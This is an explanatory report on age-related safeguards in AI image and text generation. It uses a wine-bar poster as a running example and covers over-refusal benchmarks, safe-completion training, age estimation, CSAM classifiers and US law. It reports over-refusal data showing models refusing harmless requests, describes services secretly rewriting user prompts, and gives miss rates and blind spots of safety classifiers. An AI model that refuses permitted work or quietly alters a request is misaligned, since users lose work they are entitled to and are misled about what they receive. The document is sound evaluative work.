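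The most serious limit of asking is that an honest answer does not guarantee what the picture will look like. In an earlier invented example, 20% of the posters broke the advertising rule even when the model correctly interpreted the women as adults. Suppose the owner's answer did not lower that figure, and each bad poster counted as a prohibited output with a loss of 1,000. Asking would then have a slightly lower expected loss than answering without asking (about 198 compared with 211), but refusing would be far better than either, at about 10. An answer such as "forties" should help more than "adults", because the women could look somewhat younger than intended and still appear over 25. Even so, the developer would need to check the finished faces before the owner saw them.

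## Refusing, answering in part or choosing a safe reading

A system that does not ask the bar owner a question can block the request because of a word, refuse after reading all of it, answer in part, or choose a harmless reading and tell the owner which one it chose.

| Reply | What the bar owner gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block on a word | An error message, because the prompt contains "girls" and "wine" | Every wine bar planning a girls' night gets the same message |
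| Refuse after reading the whole request | A poster if the model gives "wine bar" enough weight, otherwise a refusal | The model may misjudge the setting, or accept the request and draw faces that look too young |
| Answer in part | The lettering and a table of glasses, with nobody sitting at it | The owner wanted people |
| Choose a safe reading and say so | Women in their thirties, with a note about their age | Someone who wanted a different age has to try again |

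### Blocking on words

Word filters are fast, predictable and inexpensive to run. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* still includes custom block lists among the tools for its AI platform. A block list works well when a company wants to keep its chatbot from naming an unreleased product, but badly for a word like "girl", which is a poor guide to what the output will contain.

A filter on "girls" and "wine" would turn away the bar owner and also miss harmless prompts that lead to the same poster of drinkers who look underage. A request for "friends sharing a bottle of wine" doesn't mention age, but the friends could still look sixteen. Dinkar and colleagues found people who looked under 18 in pictures from prompts that never mentioned youth. A longer word list would catch more of these prompts but also turn away more honest users.

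Language models can learn in training to refuse safe questions that sound unsafe. Röttger and colleagues created XSTest in 2023 to detect this habit. It has 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types. One type uses words with two senses, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" XSTest also has 200 unsafe questions, made by slightly changing the safe ones, so that a model can't score well by answering everything.

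Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt, fully refused 7 of the 25 questions with double meanings and partly refused another 6. It did worst on questions where the context made an alarming word safe, such as one about building a weapon in the game Minecraft. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions of this kind, although it mostly recognized the safe context. Röttger and colleagues call this fault lexical overfitting, meaning that the model is too sensitive to particular words. A model with this fault might understand that the poster is for a wine bar and still refuse because of the word "girls".

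Across all ten types, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its system prompt and 14% without it. Another model, which had no safety instructions, fully refused less than 1% of the safe questions but complied with even the most unsafe ones. Adding a safety prompt reduced its unsafe answers but raised its full refusals of safe questions to 9.6%.

### Over-refusal in newer models

XSTest is now so easy for leading models that it can't distinguish between them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026 on prompts from ten public benchmarks. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other developers agreed.

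| Test | Harmless prompts | Range of refusal rates across six models |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% to 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% to 45.2% |

The two harder tests use prompts chosen because they tend to cause needless refusals, so these rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. They do show that models still react to requests that only look dangerous. Models may have improved on XSTest partly because developers have had its questions since 2023.

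The rates include only refusals the model wrote, not blocks by separate filters. For one model, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so a user would experience 23.6% as refusals. The developer needs to distinguish the two, because retraining the model would not change the classifier's decisions.

Word matching is also an unreliable way to count refusals. When Jordan counted replies that opened with typical refusal phrases, one model appeared to refuse 32.8% of all prompts, but the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. Another appeared to refuse 7.0%, but the judges found 11.5%, because it declined in more conversational language.

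Sending the same words again seldom helps. Jordan resubmitted each refused harmless prompt four times and found that 2% to 15% of them, depending on the model, got a mixture of answers and refusals. A looser count raised the share to between 22% and 35%. Adding the women's ages would probably help the bar owner more than resending the request.

A low refusal rate is not enough to show that a model is good, since a model could achieve it by answering everything. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that refusal rates alone rank models wrongly on biological research prompts. It adds 15 prompts with no legitimate research context, which a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time, and tests 19 models on each of these prompts five times.

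For image models, *OVERT* (2025) provides 4,600 harmless prompts designed to cause needless refusals and 1,785 unsafe prompts, in nine categories. Developers can use the test to compare services, but it doesn't measure how many legitimate customers, such as wine bars, their own service turns away.

### Rewarding a safe answer

A model that refuses based on the user's supposed intent can treat two nearly identical requests very differently. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to either comply fully or refuse outright. The researchers wrote two questions that asked for the same technical details about igniting firework material from a distance, but one sounded slightly more suspicious. o3 answered the less suspicious one in full and refused the other.

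In August 2025, OpenAI described safe completion, the method it had used instead for GPT-5. The model learns to help as far as the safety rules allow, and its training score depends on what the answer contains.

In the first stage of training, OpenAI gives an existing model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, and has it reason about the policy before answering. A judge model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the new model on the remaining examples, so it learns to apply the rules without seeing them. The examples teach the new model to answer harmless requests fully, to give only general information when the policy restricts a subject, and to refuse when no part of a request is safe. A refusal should include a brief reason and suggest an alternative.

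The second stage uses reinforcement learning. For each answer the model tries, the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it complies with the policy, both from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The scores below are invented for a request that the policy restricts.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
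|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General information | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Under refusal training, the reward depends on whether the model refused correctly. Another approach gives the model the most reward for being as useful as it can within the rules.

OpenAI's policy on illegal activity used to have the model refuse if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The test is now whether the answer would make the harm materially easier. The model may give a broad overview of car thieves' methods, for example, but not practical guidance. The one exception is when a user announces a plan to hurt people, in which case the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to someone else.

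For the main comparison, the researchers used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in safety training. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. GPT-5 improved on o3 by 9 percentage points on the unclear prompts, though those two models differ in more than safety training.

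People who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior. They rated 90% of the smaller safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

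Some of the reported gain in helpfulness comes from the scoring. The automatic grader gave a plain refusal the lowest score, 1 out of 4, so a model that added safety advice or alternatives would score higher by definition. This probably accounts for much of the gain of more than one point on malicious prompts. The human comparisons are better evidence because the reviewers did not use that scale. OpenAI also reports that the smaller model became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity.

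The formula penalizes rare but very serious mistakes too lightly, because a severe violation earns 0, the same as a useless refusal. Suppose a full answer is a severe violation in one of 76 cases and earns a reward of 1 in the other 75. Its average reward is about 0.99, well above the 0.60 for general information, however terrible the violation is. In the earlier cost calculation, the same 1.3% risk was enough to make refusing better than answering. A developer who uses this reward therefore needs another safeguard against the worst outcomes.

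Safe completion suits the question about how much wine to buy for a girls' night. The model could recommend an amount per adult guest without finding out whether the user means adults or children. That answer is useful to people who mean adults and of little help to anyone planning to serve children. A request for a picture is harder because any face in it has to look some age. The model could leave the people out or choose an age for them.

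*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals toward an explanation and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. If the football coach asked for a poster of children with wine, the service could decline to include the wine and offer the same poster with lemonade.

### How people react to refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* tested how people feel about different kinds of refusal by asking 480 people in the United States to imagine a benign or malicious reason for a question and then rate a prepared reply. Each person rated eight replies. The replies were plain refusals, refusals with reasons, refusals that offered something related, partial answers and full answers.

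Participants liked full answers best and partial answers next. Partial answers lowered their positive ratings less than half as much as plain refusals did. Ratings were most strongly related to whether the reply matched participants' expectations, and hardly at all to the motive they had imagined.

People liked the partial answers partly because it wasn't clear that anything had been left out. The researchers defined these answers as replies that appear cooperative but are "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", without any statement of refusal. A bar owner who received a poster of wine glasses with no people and no explanation might conclude that the tool was bad at drawing people. None of the five replies gave a partial answer and also explained what it left out. Such a reply would be more honest, but the study doesn't show whether people would like it as much.

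The ratings also don't show where the safety boundary should be, because participants who imagined a malicious motive preferred a full answer too. Participants were playing a role and saw only one reply to each question, so a real customer with a deadline might react more strongly to a refusal.

The researchers also found that nine language models rarely gave partial answers. This may be partly because the reward models that developers use to grade answers during training often ranked partial answers lowest. The study appeared two months before OpenAI described safe completion, so newer models may give partial answers more often.

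### Drawing adults by default

An image service can choose a safe reading by adding an age before passing the prompt to the image model. For the poster, it might change "girls" to "women in their thirties", since "adults" would be too broad for the advertising rule. Castleman and Korolova found that even a stated age does not guarantee the result.

Automatic prompt rewriting is already common. Vercel, which gives developers access to other companies' models, lists an option, on by default, in which Google's Gemini rewrites prompts for the video model Veo. Its stated purpose is to enhance prompts. A service could use the same step to add ages, though the listing is not evidence that Google does so.

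Other services let developers restrict the ages of people that a model may draw. Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes three choices for its Imagen models: people of all ages, adults only, or no people. The default was adults only for most versions but all ages for Imagen 4. A developer who relied on the default could therefore have lost the restriction by moving to Imagen 4.

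It is now less clear whether these settings will remain available. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* announced that Imagen would shut down as early as 17 August 2026. It lists the age setting as "Not supported" in the replacement models, which allow pictures of people by default. Google's *Vertex AI V1 API*, last updated in April 2026, still lists all three choices. The two pages cover different developer tools, which may explain the conflict. A developer who relied on the adults-only setting should test whether the replacement has an equivalent and, if it doesn't, put the age in the prompt.

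Google is stricter about video. Veo rejects requests to depict children unless the developer selects all ages and Google has put the project on an approved list. A reply to the user matstops in the thread *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation* says that in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, the newer versions allow depictions only of adults.

An adults-only setting would not prevent most of the bad posters in the earlier invented example, because they showed adults who looked too young. Rewriting the request to specify women in their thirties could prevent more of them. No published study appears to have measured how well such rewrites work.

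### Changing a request without saying so

The football coach would be annoyed to receive a poster of women in their thirties eating pizza. If the service added an age to the prompt without saying so, the coach might try "girls" several more times and get the same result. The Decoder called this kind of hidden rewriting covert moderation when ChatGPT did it for DALL-E 3.

Users sometimes can't tell that a service has changed their request. Suppose a historian asks for a picture of girls working in a Victorian cotton mill, and the service rewrites the request to show adults. The picture looks convincing, so the historian might publish it as an illustration of child labor. The rewrite made the picture inaccurate without preventing any prohibited content.

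OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models to be explicit when they can't fulfil an instruction. A service that follows this principle should tell users when it overrides an age they gave. The bar owner gave no age, so choosing one doesn't override anything, but a short note such as "I drew women in their thirties because the scene includes wine" still helps by showing the owner what to change.

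The *Model Spec* also distinguishes firm rules from defaults that context can override. For example, a request for a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing. Drawing people as adults could be a similar default in ordinary scenes. If the user mentioned an under-12 team, the model could then draw children with pizza, but no context would allow it to draw them with wine.

### Who bears the cost of over-refusal

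A bar owner whose request is refused loses a few minutes. An age restriction is a much greater burden on people whose work or family life involves children, because they run into it repeatedly and drawings of adults don't help them.

In *Request allowlist access for personGeneration*, Pereira asked Google for permission to generate images of minors with one of its models. His company in Brazil makes picture books in which the main character is the buyer's child, and it collects parental consent. The reply on Google's developer forum advised him to contact his sales representative, if he had one, or try another forum. A small publisher is probably less likely than a large customer to have a sales representative.

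Other developers on the forum made similar requests. Little_Learning_Lab posted *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation (image-to-video, minors)* because it could not animate the cartoon children in its educational videos. Documentary makers posted *Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* because they wanted to animate childhood photographs of women who are now mothers and grandmothers. A child development service in Turkey, which works with parents' consent, posted *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation (image-to-video)*.

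These posts are the developers' own accounts, and they don't show how common the problem is. The pictures were also meant to show children, so a better reading of "girl" would not have helped. Google has good reason to be careful with photographs of real children, because it can't easily check that the person uploading them has permission. That reason is weaker for cartoon characters that aren't based on real children.

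Teachers and paediatric staff face the same difficulty. A picture of an adult doesn't help a nurse who needs a leaflet about inhalers for six-year-olds. Women who call themselves and their friends girls have a different problem, because a model that refuses their requests is treating their usual way of speaking as a warning sign.

Restrictions can also block harmless requests that are clearly worded. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer reports that a prompt for a dog walking in a park worked, but failed after the developer added an adult man in jogging clothes. According to the error message, generating people required Google's approval. Specifying an adult didn't help because the restriction applied to people of any age.

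### How many refusals one error is worth

There is a strong case for accepting many needless refusals of requests involving children. A user who is refused can reword the request, use a photograph or hire an illustrator. But a sexual image of a child is illegal as soon as it exists, and nobody can be sure of recalling every copy. OpenAI bans such images in every context and tells its models to default to inaction if two of its highest-level principles conflict.

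A refusal is justified only if it prevents an error that a less restrictive method would allow. Suppose that 100,000 people send harmless prompts containing "girls", and 10 of them would receive a prohibited picture. Blocking the word would prevent all 10 pictures but needlessly turn away the other 99,990 people, or about 10,000 for each picture prevented. If drawing adults by default prevented 8 of the 10 and gave 5,000 people the wrong picture, it would fail only 625 people for each picture prevented.

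Blocking the word instead of drawing adults by default would therefore prevent two more pictures and inconvenience another 94,990 people, or about 47,500 for each picture. Someone who would accept 10,000 needless refusals to prevent one prohibited picture should prefer blocking the word to doing nothing, but drawing adults by default to blocking the word. These numbers are invented, and a different default might work much less well. The comparison still shows that the seriousness of an error does not by itself justify the most restrictive way of preventing it.

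The acceptable number of refusals also depends on what the picture would show. Preventing a poster of a drinker who looks 23 might justify a few needless refusals. For sexual content, a developer could reasonably refuse whenever there is any doubt that someone is an adult. This would affect far fewer people than blocking the word "girl", because most requests containing it have nothing to do with sex. An honest adult user could also usually remove the doubt by stating an age.

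Under such a policy, the coach's pizza party and the nurse's inhaler leaflet would raise no concern. A medical illustration of a rash on a toddler's chest is harder, because a filter may flag the bare skin even though the purpose is clinical. A general-purpose service might refuse it and leave such pictures to a specialist medical tool, but then the nurse would need the hospital to have one.

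## Checking the output for apparent age

A service can interpret the bar owner's prompt correctly, try to draw adults, and still produce a poster of women who look nineteen. Catching this requires a check on the finished picture, because the same prompt can produce both good and bad posters. In the earlier invented example, 24 of every 100 posters made from the same prompt showed someone who looked too young. A prompt filter would either block the 76 good posters along with the bad ones or let all 24 bad ones through.

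### Separate checks on the prompt and the picture

Georges, whose company sells such checks, told Belanger that a service should block obviously malicious prompts, flag suspicious ones, and then check the output even when the prompt was benign. He recommended using several systems separate from the image generator for this, because the generator's learned biases are part of the problem. If a model has learned that women at a girls' night look nineteen, it is unlikely to flag a poster that shows them that way.

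Some people who don't sell safeguards agree with him. In a foreword to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), the co-chairs of the Attorney General Alliance's AI task force call for "layered defenses" instead of a single technical control. They cite their enforcement experience, not a test of any product.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a test of the product's checks. The company wrote prompts to provoke violations of its policies, used a grader model to identify the pictures that broke them, and counted how many of those pictures each check caught. The product has a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before drawing.

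| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke policy | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The image check caught 129 bad pictures (19%) that the prompt check missed in standard mode, and 184 (40%) in thinking mode. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so the bad pictures that remain probably come from prompts that are harder to recognize.

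These figures also roughly show how independent the two checks are. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 22.8% × 12.7%, or 2.9%, of the bad pictures in standard mode. The actual figure was 3.9%, so they miss the same pictures somewhat more often than independent checks would. In thinking mode, the expected and actual figures are almost the same (12.1% and 12.5%).

The test covered every kind of prohibited content, so it doesn't show how well the checks judge age. The results also don't include the number of acceptable pictures the checks blocked, which is what the bar owner would most like to know.

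### How a check on the picture works

A simple age check combines two measurements. One program finds the faces in the picture and estimates an age for each. Another scores the picture for content that the policy forbids around young people, such as alcohol. The service stops the picture if

$$\min_j \hat{a}_j < b \quad \text{and} \quad R > r$$

where *â<sub>j</sub>* is the estimated age of person *j*, *b* is the minimum age, *R* is the score for restricted content and *r* is its threshold. The rule uses the youngest face because one teenager with a glass of wine is enough to spoil the poster. It requires both conditions because nobody objects to children with pizza or adults with wine.

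The filter released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 linked age and content without estimating anyone's age. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) describe its design in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The filter used CLIP to compare each finished picture with stored numbers for 17 unwanted concepts. It replaced the picture with a black image if, for any concept *k*,

$$\cos(i, c_k) > t_k - \delta$$

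Here cos(*i*, *c<sub>k</sub>*) measures how similar the picture is to the concept, and *t<sub>k</sub>* is the threshold for that concept. The filter also had three stored concepts related to young children. If the picture matched one of these, δ changed from zero to a small positive number, which lowered all 17 thresholds. A picture that was just acceptable with an adult in it could therefore fail with a child in it, but a child's presence alone did not block a picture.

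Newer services can use a model that reasons about the whole picture, as OpenAI did with its monitor for GPT-4o's images. Such a model could take account of a "40" on a birthday cake, which a program that analyzes only faces would miss.

### How accurately software estimates age

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs a continuing test of software that examines a face and returns an estimated age. One of its main measures is the mean absolute error,

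$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{a}_i - a_i|$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is a person's real age and *â<sub>i</sub>* is the estimate. If the software judges people of 20, 24 and 31 to be 22, 23 and 34, it is wrong by 2, 1 and 3 years, and its mean absolute error is 2 years.

In 2014, the best age-estimation software had an average error of 4.3 years and came within five years of the right age for 67% of people. Hanaoka, Grother and colleagues tested six newer algorithms in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024). Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that the algorithms' average errors ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years in a test focused on ages 13 to 16. By October 2024, the lowest error for that age group was 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

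The algorithm with an error of 1.88 years recognized only 57% of the 13-to-16-year-olds as being in that age range. Even a small error can cause a miss, because a 16-year-old who looks a year older falls outside the range.

Across a wider range of ages, the best average error on border-crossing photographs was about 2.75 years (Biometric Update, *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*). NIST has since published newer results. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* (January 2026) covers one round, and ROC (2026), an American vendor, advertised its ranking in the latest results in March. The best software is therefore probably somewhat more accurate now.

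The 2.75-year error is an average of 26 errors, one for each combination of two sexes and 13 ages. Errors of 2 years for men and 3.5 for women, for example, would give the same average. A developer checking girls' night posters needs the error for women in their twenties and thirties, which could be higher or lower than the average.

Accuracy can also vary with where people come from. NIST ranks algorithms by world region, and Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance* describes one that came first for Europe, East Africa, and East and South Asia. Region is only a rough substitute for ethnic group, since many people in Britain have ancestors from elsewhere. NIST now also reports errors by the number of pixels between a person's pupils. This matters for the poster because the faces of four women around a table appear much smaller than the face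 in a passport photograph.

All these errors are differences between an estimate and a real age, which a drawn person does not have. Suppose a real woman of 31 looks 24 to most people. Software that estimates 24 is off by seven years by NIST's measure, but it has given the right answer for a rule about how old drinkers look. To test how well software applies such a rule, a developer would have to compare its estimates with the judgments of ordinary viewers.

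### Setting the bar above the legal age

Suppose a policy forbids showing anyone who looks under 18 in certain kinds of scene. If the software passed every face with an estimated age of 18 or more, it would pass many that look 17. Some British shops handle the same uncertainty with a policy called Challenge 25. Staff ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification, although the legal age for buying alcohol is 18.

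The effect of a higher bar is easy to calculate if the software's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero. With a mean absolute error of 2.75 years, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = 2.75 \times \sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 3.4 \text{ years}$$

which gives the following results.

| Minimum estimated age | Faces of 17 that pass | Faces of 22 that fail | Faces of 30 that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 39% | 12% | Under 0.1% |
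| 21 | 12% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 1% | 81% | 7% |

Raising the minimum apparent age from 18 to 25 stops nearly all the 17-year-old faces that would otherwise pass. The adults most affected are those in their early twenties, most of whom now fail the check.

Real software can do worse than this. In NIST's first Challenge 25 results, Biometric Update reported false positive rates from 4.7% to 35.3% on application photographs. A false positive is someone under the age limit whom the software estimates to be old enough to go unchallenged. Some of those algorithms had average errors larger than 2.75 years, and real errors need not follow a bell curve. An algorithm might consistently overestimate teenagers' ages.

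According to Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark, coming soon*, early results suggested that age estimation with suitable thresholds might work as well as checking the date of birth on an identity document. A shop can also check the document itself if the software wrongly flags a shopper of 22. An image service has no document to check for a woman in a generated poster, so it has to discard the picture or generate another.

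The poster needs a higher cutoff because its threshold is 25 rather than 18. Under the same assumptions, the software would have to require an estimated age of about 32 to stop 99% of faces that look 24. A woman who looks 35 would fail that cutoff 19% of the time. If the poster showed four such women and the errors were independent, at least one would fail in 57% of posters. If all four looked 40, at least one would fail in about 4%. A developer whose system draws adults by default should therefore choose the default age and the cutoff together, because "women in their thirties" may satisfy the advertising rule but still fail the check.

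### False alarms in a million pictures

Even an accurate check can raise more false alarms than correct ones, because most pictures are acceptable. In a made-up example, suppose a service makes 1,000,000 pictures and 1% of them break its rule about age. If the check catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it raises 9,500 correct alarms and 19,800 false ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
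|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

Only 32% of the flagged pictures break the rule, so about two in three flags are mistakes. The check is still useful because it would reduce the share of users who receive a prohibited picture from one in 100 to about one in 1,900.

If only 100 of the million pictures broke the rule, the same check would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag almost 20,000 acceptable ones. About one flag in 210 would be correct, so a developer should not automatically suspend a user whose picture fails the check, especially when the prompt was harmless.

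OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) puts the total across the company's products at more than 3 billion images a week. An age check that wrongly flagged 2% of them would stop about 60 million acceptable images a week. Limiting the check to scenes where age matters would avoid most of these mistakes. If one image in 100 showed alcohol and the check ran only on those, it would wrongly stop about 600,000 a week.

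The rate of false alarms also depends on what people ask for. In OpenAI's tests, the filters for GPT-4o's images avoided over-refusal in 99.6% of cases on prompts based on real-world scenarios, compared with 94.1% on prompts derived from attacks.

A service can make false alarms less disruptive by drawing the picture again before it tells the user anything. In the example with 10,000 bad pictures, 29,300 users would wait for a second attempt. If that attempt carried the same risks as the first, only about 860 of them would still have no picture, and about 15 would receive a bad one that the check missed. In practice, some prompts are riskier than others, so more of the second attempts would fail. The service could make failure less likely by adding an older age to the prompt before it tries again.

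### What developers disclose

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-4o image generation gives unusually specific figures for a classifier that separates children from adults. The classifier examines pictures that users upload, not pictures that the model generates, and labels each one as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. If a picture shows both an adult and a child, the classifier should label it "child".

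On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier correctly labeled 97% of the photorealistic children, but only 80% of the images it labeled "child" belonged in that category. It correctly labeled 77.6% of the photorealistic adults and gave about 206 of the 919 adult images another label. OpenAI tuned it to treat borderline cases as children and warns that the classifier may flag younger-looking adults. More than half of the photorealistic people in the test were children, so a larger share of the "child" labels would be wrong among users who mostly upload pictures of adults.

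The same system card describes separate checks on generated images, including a CSAM classifier made by Thorn. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from the video company Runway, gives a similar outline without error rates. The company compares everything users provide with databases of known CSAM and runs a classifier to find new material. The databases contain digital fingerprints of images that people have already identified, so matching against them can't detect a picture that a model has just made, and checking generated images depends on classifiers.

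OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new classifier of this kind on 16 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), vetted organizations can use it for free, and it also indicates whether material may be AI-generated. OpenAI estimated that, on user-uploaded images, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so each flag would be nearly twice as likely to be correct.

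Early users' results show why one accuracy figure is not enough. Reviewers at fal, which tested the classifier, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures measure different things, and the companies' users may also differ. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) points out that precision can be very different on a test set and on real traffic. ROOST, which makes free safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the launch, adds that organizations can use the classifier only if they are able to review and report flagged material.

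OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for the classifier, with results by age, race and sex. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children roughly two and a half to four times as often. The classifier also performed worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video.

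Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for revealing the gap and expect similar biases in other companies' classifiers, which have no published model cards. Nobody can test that expectation until those companies publish results too. The disclosure is also about detecting abuse, so a low error rate would not help with the wine-bar poster, which contains none. The poster needs a check on how old ordinary adults look, and none of these figures measures how accurate such a check is on finished pictures.

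### Adults who look young

Some adults look like teenagers, and a check for apparent age will treat them as teenagers. This causes little harm when the person is imaginary, because the service can draw someone else. It is more serious when a 28-year-old woman uploads her own photograph and asks to appear in a birthday card with a glass of champagne. An identity document could prove her age, but she would still look like a teenager to anyone who received the card.

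A developer could accept proof of age for the birthday card and still refuse the picture for an alcohol advertisement, where apparent age matters. The developer should then explain that the refusal was based on how old the person in the picture looks, not on a belief that the user had lied.

Errors in the image model and the age estimator can also combine. Castleman and Korolova found that some image models drew Black girls who looked older than white girls of the same stated age. If an age estimator also judged Black faces to be older, it would be more likely to pass a picture of a Black teenager. Testing each system on its own would understate their combined error.

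### Drawings and stylized figures

Age estimators learn from photographs, and NIST tests them on images such as mugshots and border photos. A cartoon may give an adult large eyes, a small nose and smooth skin, which are signs of youth in a real face. The software may mistake a cartoon adult for a child, or fail to find a face at all. OpenAI's classifier for uploads avoids the problem by putting drawings in the "no photorealistic person" category, but it therefore does not assess their age.

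People also judge a drawn figure's age by its body proportions, its clothes and how it compares with other figures in the same style. A wedding ring or an office desk can suggest an adult even when the face is only two dots and a line. A model that reasons about the whole picture could use these clues too, though they are easier to misread than a realistic face. A character's official age is weaker evidence, because an artist can say a figure is 300 years old but draw it as a child.

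There is some evidence that software can detect abuse in drawings. SafetyKit, another early user of OpenAI's new classifier, found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. That figure doesn't measure how often the classifier wrongly flags drawings of adults, which would matter to an artist whose adult characters have large eyes.

### Text has no face

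A check on a story has to work out a character's age from the text, and the evidence may be spread over several sentences. If a character was born in 2009 and the story takes place in 2024, she is 14 or 15, but neither year reveals her age on its own. A checker that examined one paragraph at a time would miss this if the two years appeared in different paragraphs.

The checker must also track which character each name or description refers to. In a story about a mother and her teenage daughter at a wedding, the text may call both of them "the girl" at some point, for instance when the mother remembers her youth. A word filter might flag a harmless scene in which the mother drinks champagne in the present. It would miss a scene in which an underage character called Emma drinks the champagne, if her age appeared only ten pages earlier.

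OpenAI uses context-aware classifiers and abuse monitoring to check fiction for sexual content involving minors. Its human experts review a case only after a classifier flags it. Reviewers therefore don't see most private writing, but they also never see the stories that the classifier fails to flag.

Text is also harder to check in time, because an image service can hold back a picture until the check is complete, whereas a chatbot usually displays its answer as it writes. In a story about a girls' night, the user might read a scene in a wine bar before a reference to maths homework suggests that the characters are underage. The service could check the story at intervals and stop it partway, or have the model decide each character's age before it starts writing.

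## Who is responsible when nobody intended the output

When every check fails, the bar owner is responsible for the poster, because the advertising code binds advertisers whatever they intended. It is far more serious when a harmless prompt produces a sexual image of a child. Even so, criminal law protects an honest user more than the advertising code does, because criminal liability usually depends on what the person knew.

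### What the user has to know

In the United States, the main federal offences involving computer-made images are in section 2252A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Each one requires a person to act "knowingly". In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the same word in a neighbouring section requires knowledge of both the sexual content and the age of the person shown. Someone who asks for a swimming school advertisement and gets a prohibited picture did not know that the request would produce it.

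That changes when the user looks at the picture, because keeping it after that could be knowing possession. Congress wrote a narrow defence for people in this position. It applies to someone who had fewer than three images and who, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy each one or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and gave the agency access to each one. The person must not have kept the images or let anyone outside law enforcement see them, so a user who forwards the picture to the developer's help desk as a complaint could lose the defence.

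| | Receiving or distributing | Possessing, or accessing in order to view |
|---|---|---|
| Prison term without an earlier conviction | 5 to 20 years | Up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the child is under 12 or prepubescent |
| Defence that no real minor was used | Yes, unless the picture alters an image of an identifiable minor | Yes, with the same exception |
| Defence for fewer than three images | No | Yes |

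The limit of three images suits someone who stumbles on a single file better than someone who uses an image generator, since many services return four pictures per request. If each picture independently had a 1% chance of being prohibited, about four batches in a million would contain three or more prohibited pictures. If the chance were 50%, 31% of batches would. An honest user with such a prompt could lose the defence with a single request, although prosecutors would still have to prove that the user knowingly possessed the pictures.

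The defence does not cover receipt, which has the higher penalty. The first prohibited picture from a harmless prompt should not count as knowing receipt. A user who sends the same prompt again in the hope of a better result is in a weaker position, because by then they know the prompt can produce prohibited pictures.

### A real age or an apparent one

A generated person has no real age, so lawmakers and courts have to decide how much apparent age should matter. In 1996 Congress banned any sexually explicit image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor, even if its makers used only adults or a computer. The Supreme Court struck down that wording in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002, available on FindLaw).

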